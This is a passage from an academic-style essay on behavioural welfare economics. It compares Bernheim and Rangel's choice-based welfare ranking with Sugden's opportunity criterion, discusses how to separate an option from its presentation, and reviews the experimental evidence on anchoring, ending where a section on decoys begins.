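When the shop has cereal, the crackers are always in the second aisle, where she never sees them. So she never takes crackers when cereal is available, and if the shop has only those two, she takes cereal. If all these choices are in the domain, P* ranks cereal above crackers, even though she likes crackers better.

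Masatlioglu and colleagues recover her real preference by making an assumption about attention. They assume that removing a product she hasn't noticed doesn't change which products she notices. The shopper's choices then reveal more than they seem to:

| Products in the shop | In the first aisle | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, crackers, soup, cereal | Soup, cereal | Soup |
| Tea, crackers, soup | Crackers, soup | Crackers |
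| Tea, crackers | Tea, crackers | Tea |

An observer who knows only what is in the shop and what she takes can reason as follows. When the cereal runs out, she switches from soup to crackers. If she hadn't noticed the cereal, its absence would have made no difference, so she must have seen it and preferred soup. When the soup runs out as well, she switches from crackers to tea, so she must have seen the soup and preferred crackers. Since she prefers crackers to soup and soup to cereal, she prefers crackers to cereal.

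This method doesn't always tell us more than P*. The tenant may have preferred flat A all along but noticed it only when D was on the list, or may have preferred B but overlooked it when D was there. The assumption about attention allows both, so we still can't tell which flat is better for the tenant.

Bernheim answers a similar criticism, based on Rubinstein and Salant's model of people choosing from lists, by saying that it skips the first step, which is to exclude any choices in which we know people overlooked some of the options before applying P*. Masatlioglu and colleagues recognize that an earlier paper by Bernheim and Rangel allowed for this, and they direct their warning at evaluators who apply P* without asking how the person chose. Naik and Reck avoid the problem by assuming that a person's choices within any one frame are consistent, which largely rules out this kind of inattention.

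Bernheim's reply is correct, but it shows how much depends on the first step. The shopper's choices look consistent whenever crackers and cereal are both in the shop, so an evaluator would have no reason to look for a mistake. Someone would have to watch her shop, ask what she had seen, or make an assumption about her attention. Excluding the choices in which she overlooked the crackers is also not enough to correct the ranking, because she never sees crackers and cereal together, and we would have no choices left that compare the two. To apply P*, we would have to put both boxes in front of her and see which one she takes.

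## The case for protecting opportunity instead of inferring preferences

Putting the crackers and the cereal side by side would show which one the shopper prefers, if she has a preference. The economist Robert Sugden thinks she gains from seeing both even if she would take crackers one day and cereal the next and could give no reason for the change, because she can have whichever she turns out to want.

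Sugden would judge markets and policies by the opportunities they give people, without trying to find out what anyone prefers. He first set out this standard in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), using a model in which profit-seeking traders compete to deal with consumers whose choices need not be consistent. His 2018 book, *The community of advantage*, develops the idea into a general defence of markets, and Sugden (2019) summarises the book under the same title.

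### Advice to citizens

Economists usually write as if they were advising a benevolent planner, who would need to know which option is better for the new starter. Sugden instead addresses citizens. Following James Buchanan's contractarian approach, he recommends only arrangements that each citizen could accept as serving their own interests, as they see them. On this view, someone who thinks the starter should save more should raise it with the starter rather than with whoever designs the form.

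In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that people without settled preferences can still know that having more opportunity is in their interests. He compares them to a 30-year-old choosing a pension. At 80 she may want to pay for dementia care, or leave her money to a home for stray dogs. She doesn't need to know which, because a larger pension would serve her better either way. Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on the display, can reason similarly about lunch. He can't predict which he will want, but he would like to be able to get it.

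Under Sugden's Individual Opportunity Criterion, it is better for a person to have more opportunities, including opportunities to change their mind. An earlier example was a woman who plans on Monday to eat salad on Tuesday, then orders chips. In *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship* (2018), Sugden treats someone like her as a "continuing person", made up of the selves who choose at each moment. He therefore doesn't have to decide whether Monday's self or Tuesday's has the better judgement, and by his criterion a café that will sell her either dish on either day serves her well.

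### What people can do together

In a market, one person's options depend on what other people choose, so Sugden also needs a standard for what people can do together. In *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016), he describes an arrangement by listing the trades open to each person. A combination of trades is feasible if whatever some people gain, others give up. A trade is dominated for someone who could get the same goods and end up with more money. An arrangement satisfies the opportunity criterion if it meets two conditions:

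- The trades that people actually choose are feasible in combination.
- Every feasible combination that the arrangement rules out is dominated for at least one person.

Suppose a merchant has one bottle of wine, a customer has $100, and they may trade at $20 or not at all. They can't trade at $15 or $25, but the merchant could do better than $15 by selling at $20, and the customer could do better than $25 by paying $20. The arrangement satisfies the criterion as long as both want to trade or neither does.

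A ban on selling wine fails the criterion. It rules out a sale at $20, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a better version of that trade available. The ban fails even if neither wants to trade today, because the criterion concerns what people might want.

Sugden also defines a stronger version, which applies the same test to every group within the economy. He proves that a competitive equilibrium, where everyone trades freely at prices that balance supply and demand, always satisfies it. Similar, older theorems about satisfying preferences assume that people's preferences are consistent, whereas Sugden assumes only that people always value having more money.

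Sugden's slogan for the result is that people can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, when they want it and are willing to pay for it. Being willing to pay means being willing to give up whatever would induce someone to supply the thing. This offers little to someone with nothing to give up, and the criterion doesn't address how wealth is distributed. Sugden accepts that a market needs some social insurance for every citizen to expect a share of the benefits.

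### The wine buyer's two limits

At a price of $20, the wine buyer takes the bottle after drawing one ticket and keeps her money after drawing another. Anyone looking for her true limit has to ask which ticket distorted it. Someone applying the opportunity criterion doesn't, because the buyer can have the bottle for $20 whichever ticket she draws, if she is willing to pay that much. The criterion doesn't assume that she has a true limit, so there is no error to correct.

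She could still lose money by buying the bottle for $28 after one ticket and selling it back for $16 after another. But if several merchants were competing to buy and sell the same wine at about $20, she wouldn't have to pay $28 or accept $16, so changing her mind would cost her very little.

In his talk *Does behavioural public policy correct individuals' 'biases' and 'errors'?*, Sugden (2023) considers a similar case, the insurance that dealers sell with new cars. Many customers accept an expensive policy at the dealer's but would refuse a cheaper one later. They may think too much about insurance at the dealer's or too little afterwards, and Sugden argues that psychology has no standard for the right amount. He sees a failure of competition, because the dealer briefly has the customer to itself and can charge more for the same policy. A regulator can address that failure without deciding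 whether the insurance is worth having.

He also wants regulators to stop firms from deceiving customers or keeping them from rival offers. A merchant who presented the number on the ticket as an expert's valuation would break the rule against deception.

### Bernheim's defence

Sugden's approach would be less attractive if economists could infer what is good for people from their choices. He thinks most attempts to do so assume an inner rational agent. In a symposium on Sugden's 2018 book, Bernheim agreed with this criticism of most versions of behavioural welfare economics but defended his own, arguing that he counts only errors of fact or logic as mistakes.

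Sugden mostly accepts this when someone misremembers which fruit is in a box. But he objects to the study of compound interest, which treated people's valuations of a stated final sum as more reliable than their valuations of the same investment described by its growth rate. He argues that the final amount and the growth rate are like descriptions in two languages, and that neither is more correct. He considers it a kind of elitism to infer from someone's ignorance of the mathematics that her everyday decisions are mistaken.

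Bernheim replied that he was assuming only that people care about how much money they get and when. I think he is right about this case, since someone who can't work out what a growing investment will pay doesn't know what she is being offered. He has also suggested checking whether people who see only the growth rate will pay to learn the final amount, while people who see the final amount will pay nothing to learn the rate. If so, the final amount is more useful to them than the rate.

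Bernheim also pointed out that an economy either meets Sugden's stronger criterion or fails it, so the criterion can't compare two economies that both fail. Sugden accepts this and sketches an extension, in which opportunity increases when the feasible deals open to groups of people expand. Removing a barrier between two trading economies would count as an increase even if some people then faced higher prices and had fewer options. That is awkward for someone who wants to address each citizen separately, because the people with fewer options would need some assurance that freer trade would benefit them in the long run.

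### Desires instead of latent preferences

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) accepts much of Sugden's critique but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives it. If latent preferences are already in people's minds, then everyone who reverses a choice is acting against their own judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would prefer under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what anyone cares about now. For example, a person might not want to read if she knew everything, but that is no reason to take away her books.

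Thoma's solution starts from people's desires about features of the options, such as the taste, cost and healthiness of a snack, and doesn't require people to have a complete hidden ranking of the options. People combine these desires when they choose, and there may be several acceptable ways to do it. If a customer never takes liquorice when chocolate is available, chocolate presumably serves her desires better. If she switches between chocolate and bananas depending on the display, her desires may be too imprecise to determine which is better, so P* is right to leave the two unranked.

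Thoma adds that Sugden's approach also fails to rank some pairs of menus. His individual criterion ranks a menu of cake and fruit above a menu of cake alone, but it can't compare the cake and fruit menu with a menu of soup and salad.

Sugden replies that what matters to people may depend on context as much as their choices do. P* can accommodate some of this by leaving more options unranked. Shifting desires cause more trouble when we want to exclude a choice as a mistake, because to show that a person chose badly by her own standards, we have to know which standards were hers.

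Thoma raises a further doubt about her own proposal. Some people defer to others' choices out of respect, even when they think those choices are bad for the chooser. She asks why they should stop deferring when the chooser is mistaken only about how to achieve a goal.

### Whether "error" needs a true preference

Sugden and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagree about whether we can call a choice an error without assuming latent preferences. Sugden's *How Hayekian is Sunstein’s behavioural economics?* argues that "bias" and "error" have meaning only relative to a correct preference that framing and attention don't affect. Sunstein's *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics* (2023) replies that someone who buys an apple thinking it is an orange has made an error, and that we don't need a theory of latent preferences to see it.

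Sunstein is right about the apple, because we can identify the false belief. A false belief is harder to find in the case they argue about most, how much car buyers care about fuel economy. In 2012, two carmakers admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of some models. Gillingham, Houde and Benthem found that after the correction, the cars' prices fell by only 15 to 38 cents for every extra dollar of fuel spending implied by the new ratings.

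Sunstein thinks buyers probably paid too little attention to fuel costs. Sugden answers that they may have relied on their own driving experience or on what friends told them, and may have doubted the official ratings. Sunstein calls this an "explainawaytion", a word he credits to the economist Matthew Rabin, and says it needs testing. Sunstein's own explanation also needs testing, since the prices don't show what buyers were thinking.

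Bernheim has suggested that economists could present much of behavioural welfare economics as advice to citizens. Sugden agrees, but only if citizens recognise the errors that a policy is meant to correct. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so they could reasonably want a regulator to make firms display the important clauses prominently. But he sees no contractarian case for forcing carmakers to sell more efficient cars unless car buyers also admit to neglecting fuel costs.

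Lack of self-control may be an error that many people recognise. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that the question covered every part of life and began by telling people that many others had such issues. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. He has since conceded that he may have been too casual in doubting that self-control problems are common.

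Qizilbash (2021), in *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics*, connects the dispute to John Stuart Mill, who argued that adults usually know their own interests better than officials do. Evidence of poor decisions weakens Mill's argument for leaving people alone. It weakens Sugden's argument less, because Sugden doesn't require people to be good judges of their welfare. But Sugden has to give up welfare as the standard and an impartial point of view, both of which mattered to Mill.

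### Someone has to print the form

Sunstein describes a woman whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it to the others. Had the employer enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. She would be content either way, so asking her whether she is better off won't tell the employer which default to choose. Sunstein concludes that someone has to assess her welfare, perhaps by finding out what informed people choose when there is no default.

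Sugden makes a similar point about a patient whose doctor can stress either the benefits or the risks of an operation. The patient's judgement depends on which the doctor stresses, so the doctor can't use it to decide what to stress. The patient may agree to the operation and then regret it after reading a website shortly before surgery.

Sugden's criterion doesn't help with these decisions either. If the woman can switch plans freely, she has the same options whichever plan she starts in. The new employee also has the same options on either pension form. Adding a third option would give the employee more opportunity, but the firm would still have to choose a default. It could avoid a default by making everyone tick a box, but it would still have to decide which box to list first.

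The best reply available to Sugden is that someone can choose the default on other grounds, as long as they state those grounds openly. Sugden accepts that a democratic government may act paternalistically if voters have given it a mandate. It should then say that the policy makes people better off in the government's judgement, not in their own. Citizens might also agree in advance on a rule for defaults, such as using the option that the fewest people opt out of, without believing it reveals what anyone wants.

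This reply is honest, but it leaves a lot to be decided on those other grounds.

People may also care about how they come to choose. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call the opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but think it draws too little on psychology. Sugden answered an earlier argument of this kind by saying that people who value a sense of control can pursue it through their choices, for example by taking a more interesting job for less pay. That makes sense for jobs, but few people can choose an employer based on how its pension form is laid out.

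Valuing opportunity does rule out some layouts. If the firm mentioned the pension plan only in a footnote on page 40, few staff would have a real opportunity to join it. But someone has to judge how easy an option must be to find before it counts as available, and Sugden's formal criterion starts from a list of options that somebody has already drawn up.

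## Which features belong to an option and which to its presentation

Sugden needs someone to list the options, and so do other economists. To say that the new starter chose differently from the same menu, an economist must first decide that "the plan, as the default" and "the plan, by ticking a box" are the same option. The four positions differ on what counts as the same option, which explains some of their disagreement about who has made a mistake.

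### Four axioms that can conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, set out four axioms linking what a person chooses to what is best for that person. By "context" they mean much the same as a frame. For two options x and y, the axioms are:

- Normative individualism: x can be better than y for a person only if there is some context in which the person would choose x over y. If the person would choose x in every context, x is better.
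- Context-independence of choice: the person chooses the same way in every context.
- Context-independence of welfare: the same option is better in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them in that context.

Suppose a colleague of the starter takes the plan on both forms. By normative individualism, the plan is better for him whichever form he gets. He also chose it each time, so the other three axioms hold too. When people choose consistently, economists don't have to say which axiom they are relying on.

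The starter takes the pay in January and the plan in June. By consumer sovereignty, the pay was better in January and the plan was better in June. By context-independence of welfare, the same option was better both times. Normative individualism doesn't determine which, because the starter would choose the pay on one form and the plan on another. To judge which option was better each time, an economist has to drop either consumer sovereignty or context-independence of welfare.

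People who treat framing effects as mistakes drop consumer sovereignty. They keep a single ranking and conclude that the starter chose badly on one of the forms. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev doubt that this view always keeps normative individualism either, since it requires a consistency that may not come from the person's own choices.

In the same classification, Sugden drops the assumption that welfare is independent of context. The starter may want the pay in January and the plan in June, and in his view nobody is entitled to correct either choice. Sugden would rather not judge welfare at all, so the classification describes whom he defers to more than what he thinks is good for the starter.

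Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think that Bernheim and Rangel keep all four axioms by setting aside choices until the rest no longer conflict. That doesn't quite fit P*, which can handle conflicting choices within the welfare-relevant domain. P* seems instead to follow normative individualism and leave two options unranked where that axiom doesn't settle the matter. It drops the assumption, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev make for convenience, that welfare ranks every pair of options.

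Someone who thinks the starter's tastes depend on context can accept that welfare does too, or can avoid the conflict by counting the feature that changed the choice as part of the option. Sen's dinner guest refuses the last apple but takes one when there are two. If taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, all four axioms hold. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine how well this move works in Sen's cases and two other kinds. Unless some rule limits the move, it can make any choices fit the axioms, as the example of the investor Herb showed.

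### The delegation test

Bernheim and Rangel ask what would change if a planner made the decision for the person. Suppose a planner must give someone either a red car or a green one. The car is the same colour whoever picks it, so colour can be part of the option, and the planner can be guided by which car the person would pick. The time of choosing belongs to the presentation, because a planner can give a woman chips for lunch on Tuesday but can't give her "chips, chosen by her on Tuesday".

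A planner might try to keep the time of choice as part of the option by leaving out who chooses, so that the lunch is just "chips, chosen on Tuesday". If a woman plans on Monday to eat salad on Tuesday but then orders chips, a planner following her choices would have to buy her salad if he ordered on Monday and chips if he ordered on Tuesday, although she would eat at the same time either way. Bernheim and Rangel note that no existing work on such reversals adopts this standard.

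Hunger can belong to an option or to its presentation. Bernheim and Rangel treat it as relevant to welfare, since a meal does more for someone who is hungry. But Bernheim describes Norman, who orders lunch a week before a meeting. He may choose a sandwich or a salad depending on whether someone asks him at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, or at 4 pm, when he is hungry. His hunger when he orders doesn't affect how hungry he will be at the meeting, so here it is part of the presentation.

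Norman might also care about what he orders and when, apart from what he eats. Bernheim accepts this possibility but worries that we then couldn't tell from Norman's orders whether he would be better off with a sandwich or a salad that somebody else had ordered. He recommends assuming that people care about the conditions of choice only insofar as these affect what they get, because this is the least problematic way to keep choices usable as evidence. This reason is practical, and the assumption may still be false of Norman.

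### Frame separability

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) assume that person i has a most preferred option, Y\*ᵢ, and let D record which of two situations the person is in. D is a frame only if Y\*ᵢ is the same in both situations, a condition they call frame separability. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season changes which one they prefer.

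A feature can be a frame under this definition even if it makes choosing unpleasant. Suppose a new employee can leave the pension plan only by completing a long and confusing form. She may rationally stay in the plan to avoid the form, even though she would rather take the money as pay. The form is a frame because it doesn't change which outcome she wants.

Choices alone can't show whether the condition holds. Goldin and Reck define preferences by how well the options serve a person's objectives, because defining them by what the person chooses would make framing effects impossible. Frame separability is an assumption about which features to treat as frames. We can be confident that the season fails the condition because we know what people like about hot chocolate. With the pension form, we would need to know whether the default changes what the starter wants, which is part of what the firm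 was trying to find out.

### Broome's rule

John Broome's rule treats two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If it is rational for him to mind being a coward, then staying at home is a different outcome in each case. The shares that Filipović's investor Herb turns down do not affect what his Fiat shares pay, so "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are the same outcome, and his preferences remain circular.

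Broome also offers a version that lets people divide outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes unless some difference justifies a preference. In both versions, someone has to say which preferences are justified. Mamou explains that followers of Hume want to avoid this, because they think a person may prefer anything to anything as long as the preferences are consistent.

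The philosopher James Dreier suggests asking whether the person cares about the difference. We could ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home without its being cowardly. If he would stay at home, he cares about cowardice, and his circular choices make sense. Nobody could actually offer him this choice, since staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative.

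Mamou objects that the question may be about the wrong comparison. His character Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she loves skiing and isn't worried about cowardice. She chooses home over Rome because she feels homesick in Italy if she knows she could have stayed at home. Asking her about cowardice would not uncover this. We could ask about every such comparison, but that is a lot to expect of someone planning a holiday. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description containing everything the person cares about, and can't be used to check whether that description is right.

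### Where the rules disagree

We can apply the three rules to the wine buyer's anchor, the starter's default and the tenant's decoy:

| Feature | Delegation test | Frame separability | Broome's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the ticket | Presentation | Presentation | Presentation |
| Default on the form | Presentation | Presentation, unless it changes which outcome the starter wants | Part of the option, if leaving the default takes real effort |
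| Flat D on the list | Presentation | Presentation, unless it changes which flat the tenant wants | Presentation, unless it gives a reason to want A or B |

The number on the ticket is the easiest feature to assign to the presentation. The buyer could have a friend buy her the wine without anyone drawing a number, and drawing a high number gives her no reason to want the bottle. Bernheim and Rangel think it would defy common sense to treat exposure to an arbitrary number as a feature of what she buys.

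The flats also look straightforward, although economists classify the decoy, D, differently. Goldin and Reck count an irrelevant alternative as a frame, so the tenant chooses between A and B in a frame that may include D. Bernheim and Rangel keep D in the menu and allow choices to depend on the menu's other options. P* leaves A and B unranked either way.

The rules lead to different answers when the extra option gives a person a reason to choose differently. The diner who never orders the most expensive dish, for fear of seeming greedy, will order steak only if the menu also has lobster, which costs more. Under Broome's rule, steak as the most expensive dish and steak as the second most expensive are different options, provided it is rational to mind seeming greedy. Under the delegation test they are the same option, because the diner won't seem greedy if his host orders for him. They are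 also the same under frame separability if the diner minds ordering the steak but would be happy to be served it.

The more useful answer depends on who is asking. A host ordering for the diner should ignore the embarrassment, since a diner who refuses to order steak may still like getting it. A restaurant owner deciding whether to add lobster to the menu needs to count the embarrassment, because the diner will still order for himself and her decision affects how embarrassed he would be.

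Like the restaurant owner, the firm decides only which form the starter will fill in, not whether the starter gets the plan or the pay. If leaving the default takes an evening of paperwork, it is rational to prefer the pay without the lost evening, so Broome's rule treats "pay, as the default" and "pay, after an evening of paperwork" as different outcomes. The delegation test and frame separability leave the evening out of both options. Leaving it out is reasonable if the firm wants to know which outcome the starter prefers, but the firm also has to count the evening before it makes everyone choose. Calling the default a frame therefore doesn't show that V is a bias.

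On the original forms, opting out of the default took one pen stroke. Saving that stroke is a reason to keep the default, but it is so weak that it could justify doing so only for someone almost indifferent between the plan and the pay.

### People who care about choosing

The delegation test is a good guide only if an outcome is worth the same to a person no matter who picks it. Bernheim and colleagues tested this with 2,365 people who divided money with a partner. In one round, for example, participants could split $4 evenly or keep it all. In other rounds, a computer imposed one of these divisions. Participants rated seven reactions to each outcome, including guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how much each reaction mattered to them, and from that calculated what each outcome was worth in dollars.

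On average, participants valued the less equal divisions $1.03 more when the computer picked them, and the more equal divisions $0.37 more. A planner who copied people's choices would therefore overestimate how much they preferred the more equal division.

Some of the difference seems to come from knowing what else was possible. When the computer's choice came with a description of the alternative, the gap was only $0.17 for the more equal division, too small to distinguish from zero, but still $0.76 for the less equal one.

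Participants in this experiment were better off when they didn't have to choose, but in a survey by the same researchers, people seemed to value choosing for themselves. The researchers asked 482 people about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from retirement savings from 10 percent to 30 percent to help with self-control. Of these, 44 percent said the higher penalty would make them better off if they had chosen it themselves, but only 19.3 percent said so if the government imposed it. People also expected to feel much more anger and irritation if it was imposed.

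The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who imagine choosing a penalty may also imagine having a good reason to want one, and some may object to the government more than to losing a choice. Still, the two results suggest that delegating a decision can make the same outcome better or worse. The delegation test doesn't count this effect as part of the option, because the effect depends on who chooses.

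Asking people whether they want to make a choice can change how they feel about it. Bernheim and colleagues let participants quietly take a fixed sum instead of dividing the money. Having this alternative reduced the value of the original task by $0.40 to $1.01, depending on the divisions available.

One way to decide which features belong to an option is to describe the option by the mental states it produces. If someone feels guilty about how they chose to divide something, the guilt is part of the option. This approach assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. A friend's bad luck can then matter to them through the distress it causes, but not if they never hear about it. A default or an anchor would also become part of the option if it changed how people felt about what they got.

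### Judgements and evidence

Broome's rule explicitly requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide which preferences are rational. The delegation test first identifies what would change if someone else chose, which is a factual matter, but deciding to leave those changes out is a value judgement. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere, but say their method would still work and would show where the disagreement came from.

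An economist who assumes frame separability may be relying on a view about what ought to matter to a person, although the assumption sounds like a factual claim about what the person wants. If Bernheim is right that people weigh up their experience only when they have to choose, and that the weights vary with context, there may be no Y\* for a frame to leave unchanged.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev illustrate this danger with an invented politician called Smith, who has a team artificially increase his visibility on social media. An economist may think a voter should care about this because it shows that Smith can't be trusted, but the voter might consider it an acceptable way to campaign.

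One way to tell whether a feature belongs to an option is to ask the people choosing whether they care about it. Bernheim thinks some reliance on such answers is unavoidable, but less troublesome than relying on reports of happiness, because we only need to learn whether people care about something, not how much. He also suggests looking at how a feature affects the choice. If someone followed the default because the form was confusing, the default belongs to the presentation.

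The firm could offer to do the paperwork for anyone who wants to leave the default. If staff still kept the default, effort would not explain why, and Broome's rule would give the firm less reason to treat the default as part of the option. The firm could also choose the default by tossing a coin and tell staff so, to see whether they had been taking it as advice. The letting agent could ask tenants in flat A whether they like it better because flat D was on the list.

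It is harder to imagine evidence that would make the number on the ticket part of the option. Someone would have to show, for example, that the buyer enjoys the same wine more after drawing 80 than after drawing 12. If she did, it could make sense for her to pay more for it after drawing 80.

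## What experiments show about anchors, decoys and defaults

Ariely and colleagues ran a similar test with an unpleasant noise instead of the wine. Ninety students heard a high-pitched scream through headphones. They turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of money, so that 678 became $6.78, and said whether they would listen again for that sum. Then they named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Students with digits above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the others asked for $3.55.

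Afterwards the students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. Students with high numbers ranked it about the same as everyone else did. They should have ranked it as more annoying if a high number had made the noise more unpleasant. The result counts against treating the anchor's effect as a taste, although a ranking of eleven items could miss a small change in how unpleasant the noise was.

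A frame can also change a choice because the person misperceives the options, learns something from the frame, or wants to save effort. Some people may have had no preference to begin with. Experiments on anchors, decoys and defaults support different explanations.

### Prices that follow an anchor

In Ariely and colleagues' best-known experiment, 55 business students saw six ordinary products, including two bottles of wine. They said whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for each.

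The students could end up buying one of the products, under a rule that rewards honest answers. The seller draws a price at random, and the student buys at that price if it is no higher than the limit they named. A student who values a bottle at $20 may have to pay $25 for it if they name $30, or may miss the chance to buy it for $15 if they name $10.

The students' average limits for the two wines were:

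| Students, by social security digits | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Every group would pay 1.3 to 1.6 times as much for the rare wine as for the average one. Yet the highest fifth would pay more than twice as much for the average bottle as the lowest fifth would for the rare one. To a merchant who dealt with only one group, the customers would seem to know what wine is worth to them.

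More than 95 percent of the students valued the rare wine above the average one. They seem to have known which wine they preferred, but not how many dollars either was worth. Suppose one student would have given any of these answers, depending on her digits. P* would then rank the rare wine above the average one but leave the average wine and $15 unranked.

The students may have taken the digits of their identity numbers as a hint about the price, odd as that would be. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that in two experiments by Chapman and Johnson, 34 percent and 15 percent of participants said they had considered the number informative.

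Ariely and colleagues tested this explanation by giving 44 students three anchors in a row. The students heard three different noises. After each one, they said whether they would hear it again for a certain payment, then named their own price. Some were asked about 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and others about the same sums in reverse.

The first sum influenced the students' answers most. For the third noise, students who had started at 90 cents wanted 63 cents on average, and those who had started at 10 cents wanted 45, although the most recent question should have pushed them the other way. If the students had treated all three sums as evidence about noises in general, the order would not have mattered by the end. The latest sum would have mattered most if they had treated each one as evidence about the noise it came with.

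The students seem to have settled on a rough price early and kept later prices in line with it. The same thing happened in the experiment with the long noises, where students who priced the 600-second noise first asked for $5.16, while those who worked up to it from the shortest noise asked for $7.15.

The effect persisted in a market experiment, where 53 students in groups of six to eight bid for the chance to be paid for hearing the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the two kinds of group stayed apart. Students earned an average of 8 cents a noise after the low anchor and 59 cents after the high one. Sugden relies on competition to protect people who change their minds, but here competition led each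 group to something like a common price that an arbitrary question had helped to set.

Anchors can also affect decisions that don't involve money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink or listen to the noise. The question specified one minute of noise for half of them and three minutes for the rest. Those given the one-minute question later accepted up to 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and those given the three-minute question accepted up to 162. Even after tasting the drink and hearing the noise, people lacked a firm view of how much noise was as bad as the drink, so the difficulty isn't limited to putting a dollar value on an experience.

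### Later tests of anchoring

In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, who had asked students about a payment of either 10 or 50 cents for hearing the noise. The original students then asked for an average of 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 after the high one, a difference of 50 percent. The repeat, in Bologna, had 116 students, some of whom saw no anchor. Students there asked for an average of 20 cents after the low anchor and 25 after the high one, a difference of 29 percent, which could easily have arisen by chance.

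Even that difference depends on how the researchers treated extreme answers. Both teams counted any demand above $1 as $1.01, because the computer never offered more than $1. When Maniadis and colleagues used the original demands, the averages were almost identical.

In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected to calling this a failed replication. The Bologna results are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect larger than the original. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which leaves little room for a low anchor to pull them down. Someone who would otherwise move from 3 cents to 6 may also round both to 5, which would hide the anchor's effect. The length of the noise also had a smaller effect in cents than in the original experiment, and relative to that effect, the anchor's effect was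 about the same size in both experiments.

Maniadis and colleagues agree that one small experiment can't settle the matter. More broadly, they argue that a surprising result with a low p-value may still be false. As an invented example, suppose researchers test 100 surprising ideas, of which 10 are true. If their experiments detect 80 percent of the true effects and wrongly find an effect for 5 percent of the false ideas, they will announce 8 true effects and 4 or 5 false ones. If the experiments are so small that they detect only 20 percent of the true effects, the researchers will announce 2 true effects and still 4 or 5 false ones. Repeating each successful experiment with a larger sample would rule out nearly all the false effects.

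Replications with ordinary products also had conflicting results. In two that Yoon and colleagues describe, Bergman and others found anchoring for five of six products among 116 students in Sweden, while Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found it for none of six among 78 students in the United States. The American students generated a random number by computer instead of using their social security digits, which may have made it easier to see that the number meant nothing.

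Yoon and colleagues tested that explanation in new experiments with 392 students. They varied the source of the number, ran the study both in class and in a laboratory, and changed the reason they gave students for taking part. They found clear anchoring throughout, with an effect size near the middle of the range of earlier results. None of these differences explained why the earlier studies disagreed.

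The effect did depend on how the anchors compared with the prices people would plausibly pay. If most people would pay between $10 and $35 for a bottle, asking some of them about $12 and others about $30 should have more effect than asking about $200 and $300. This fits the idea that people have a range of acceptable prices, since they can easily dismiss a number far outside it.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, combines 2,601 results on many kinds of judgement, including 1,280 comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. On average, a high anchor raised answers by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect that remained large after corrections for unpublished failures. But the effect was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. The wine buyer draws her ticket from a bowl and pays with her own money, so the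 evidence for anchoring is weakest in cases like hers.

Studies that use random numbers as anchors may also differ from other studies in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem by varying the conditions in an experiment with 1,968 participants. Less informative anchors had less effect, as we would expect if people treat anchors as hints. Anchors also had less effect on people who felt they knew more about the subject. Money at stake made little difference, although the comparison across studies had suggested it would matter.

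Explaining where the number comes from may not help people ignore it, however. In *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, participants who were told more about how the anchor had been set were expected to ignore it more easily, but it affected them more. This result would be hard to explain if people followed anchors only because they mistook them for hints.

Anchoring therefore seems to happen partly because people mistake a random number for a hint and partly because they have no exact price in mind. In the first case, their price rests on a false belief, which is a good reason to disregard it. In the second, the number influences which price they pick from a range, and any price in that range is as good as another. A high number doesn't make the wine worth more in either case, so there is little support for adding V to the buyer's welfare.

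### How decoys work

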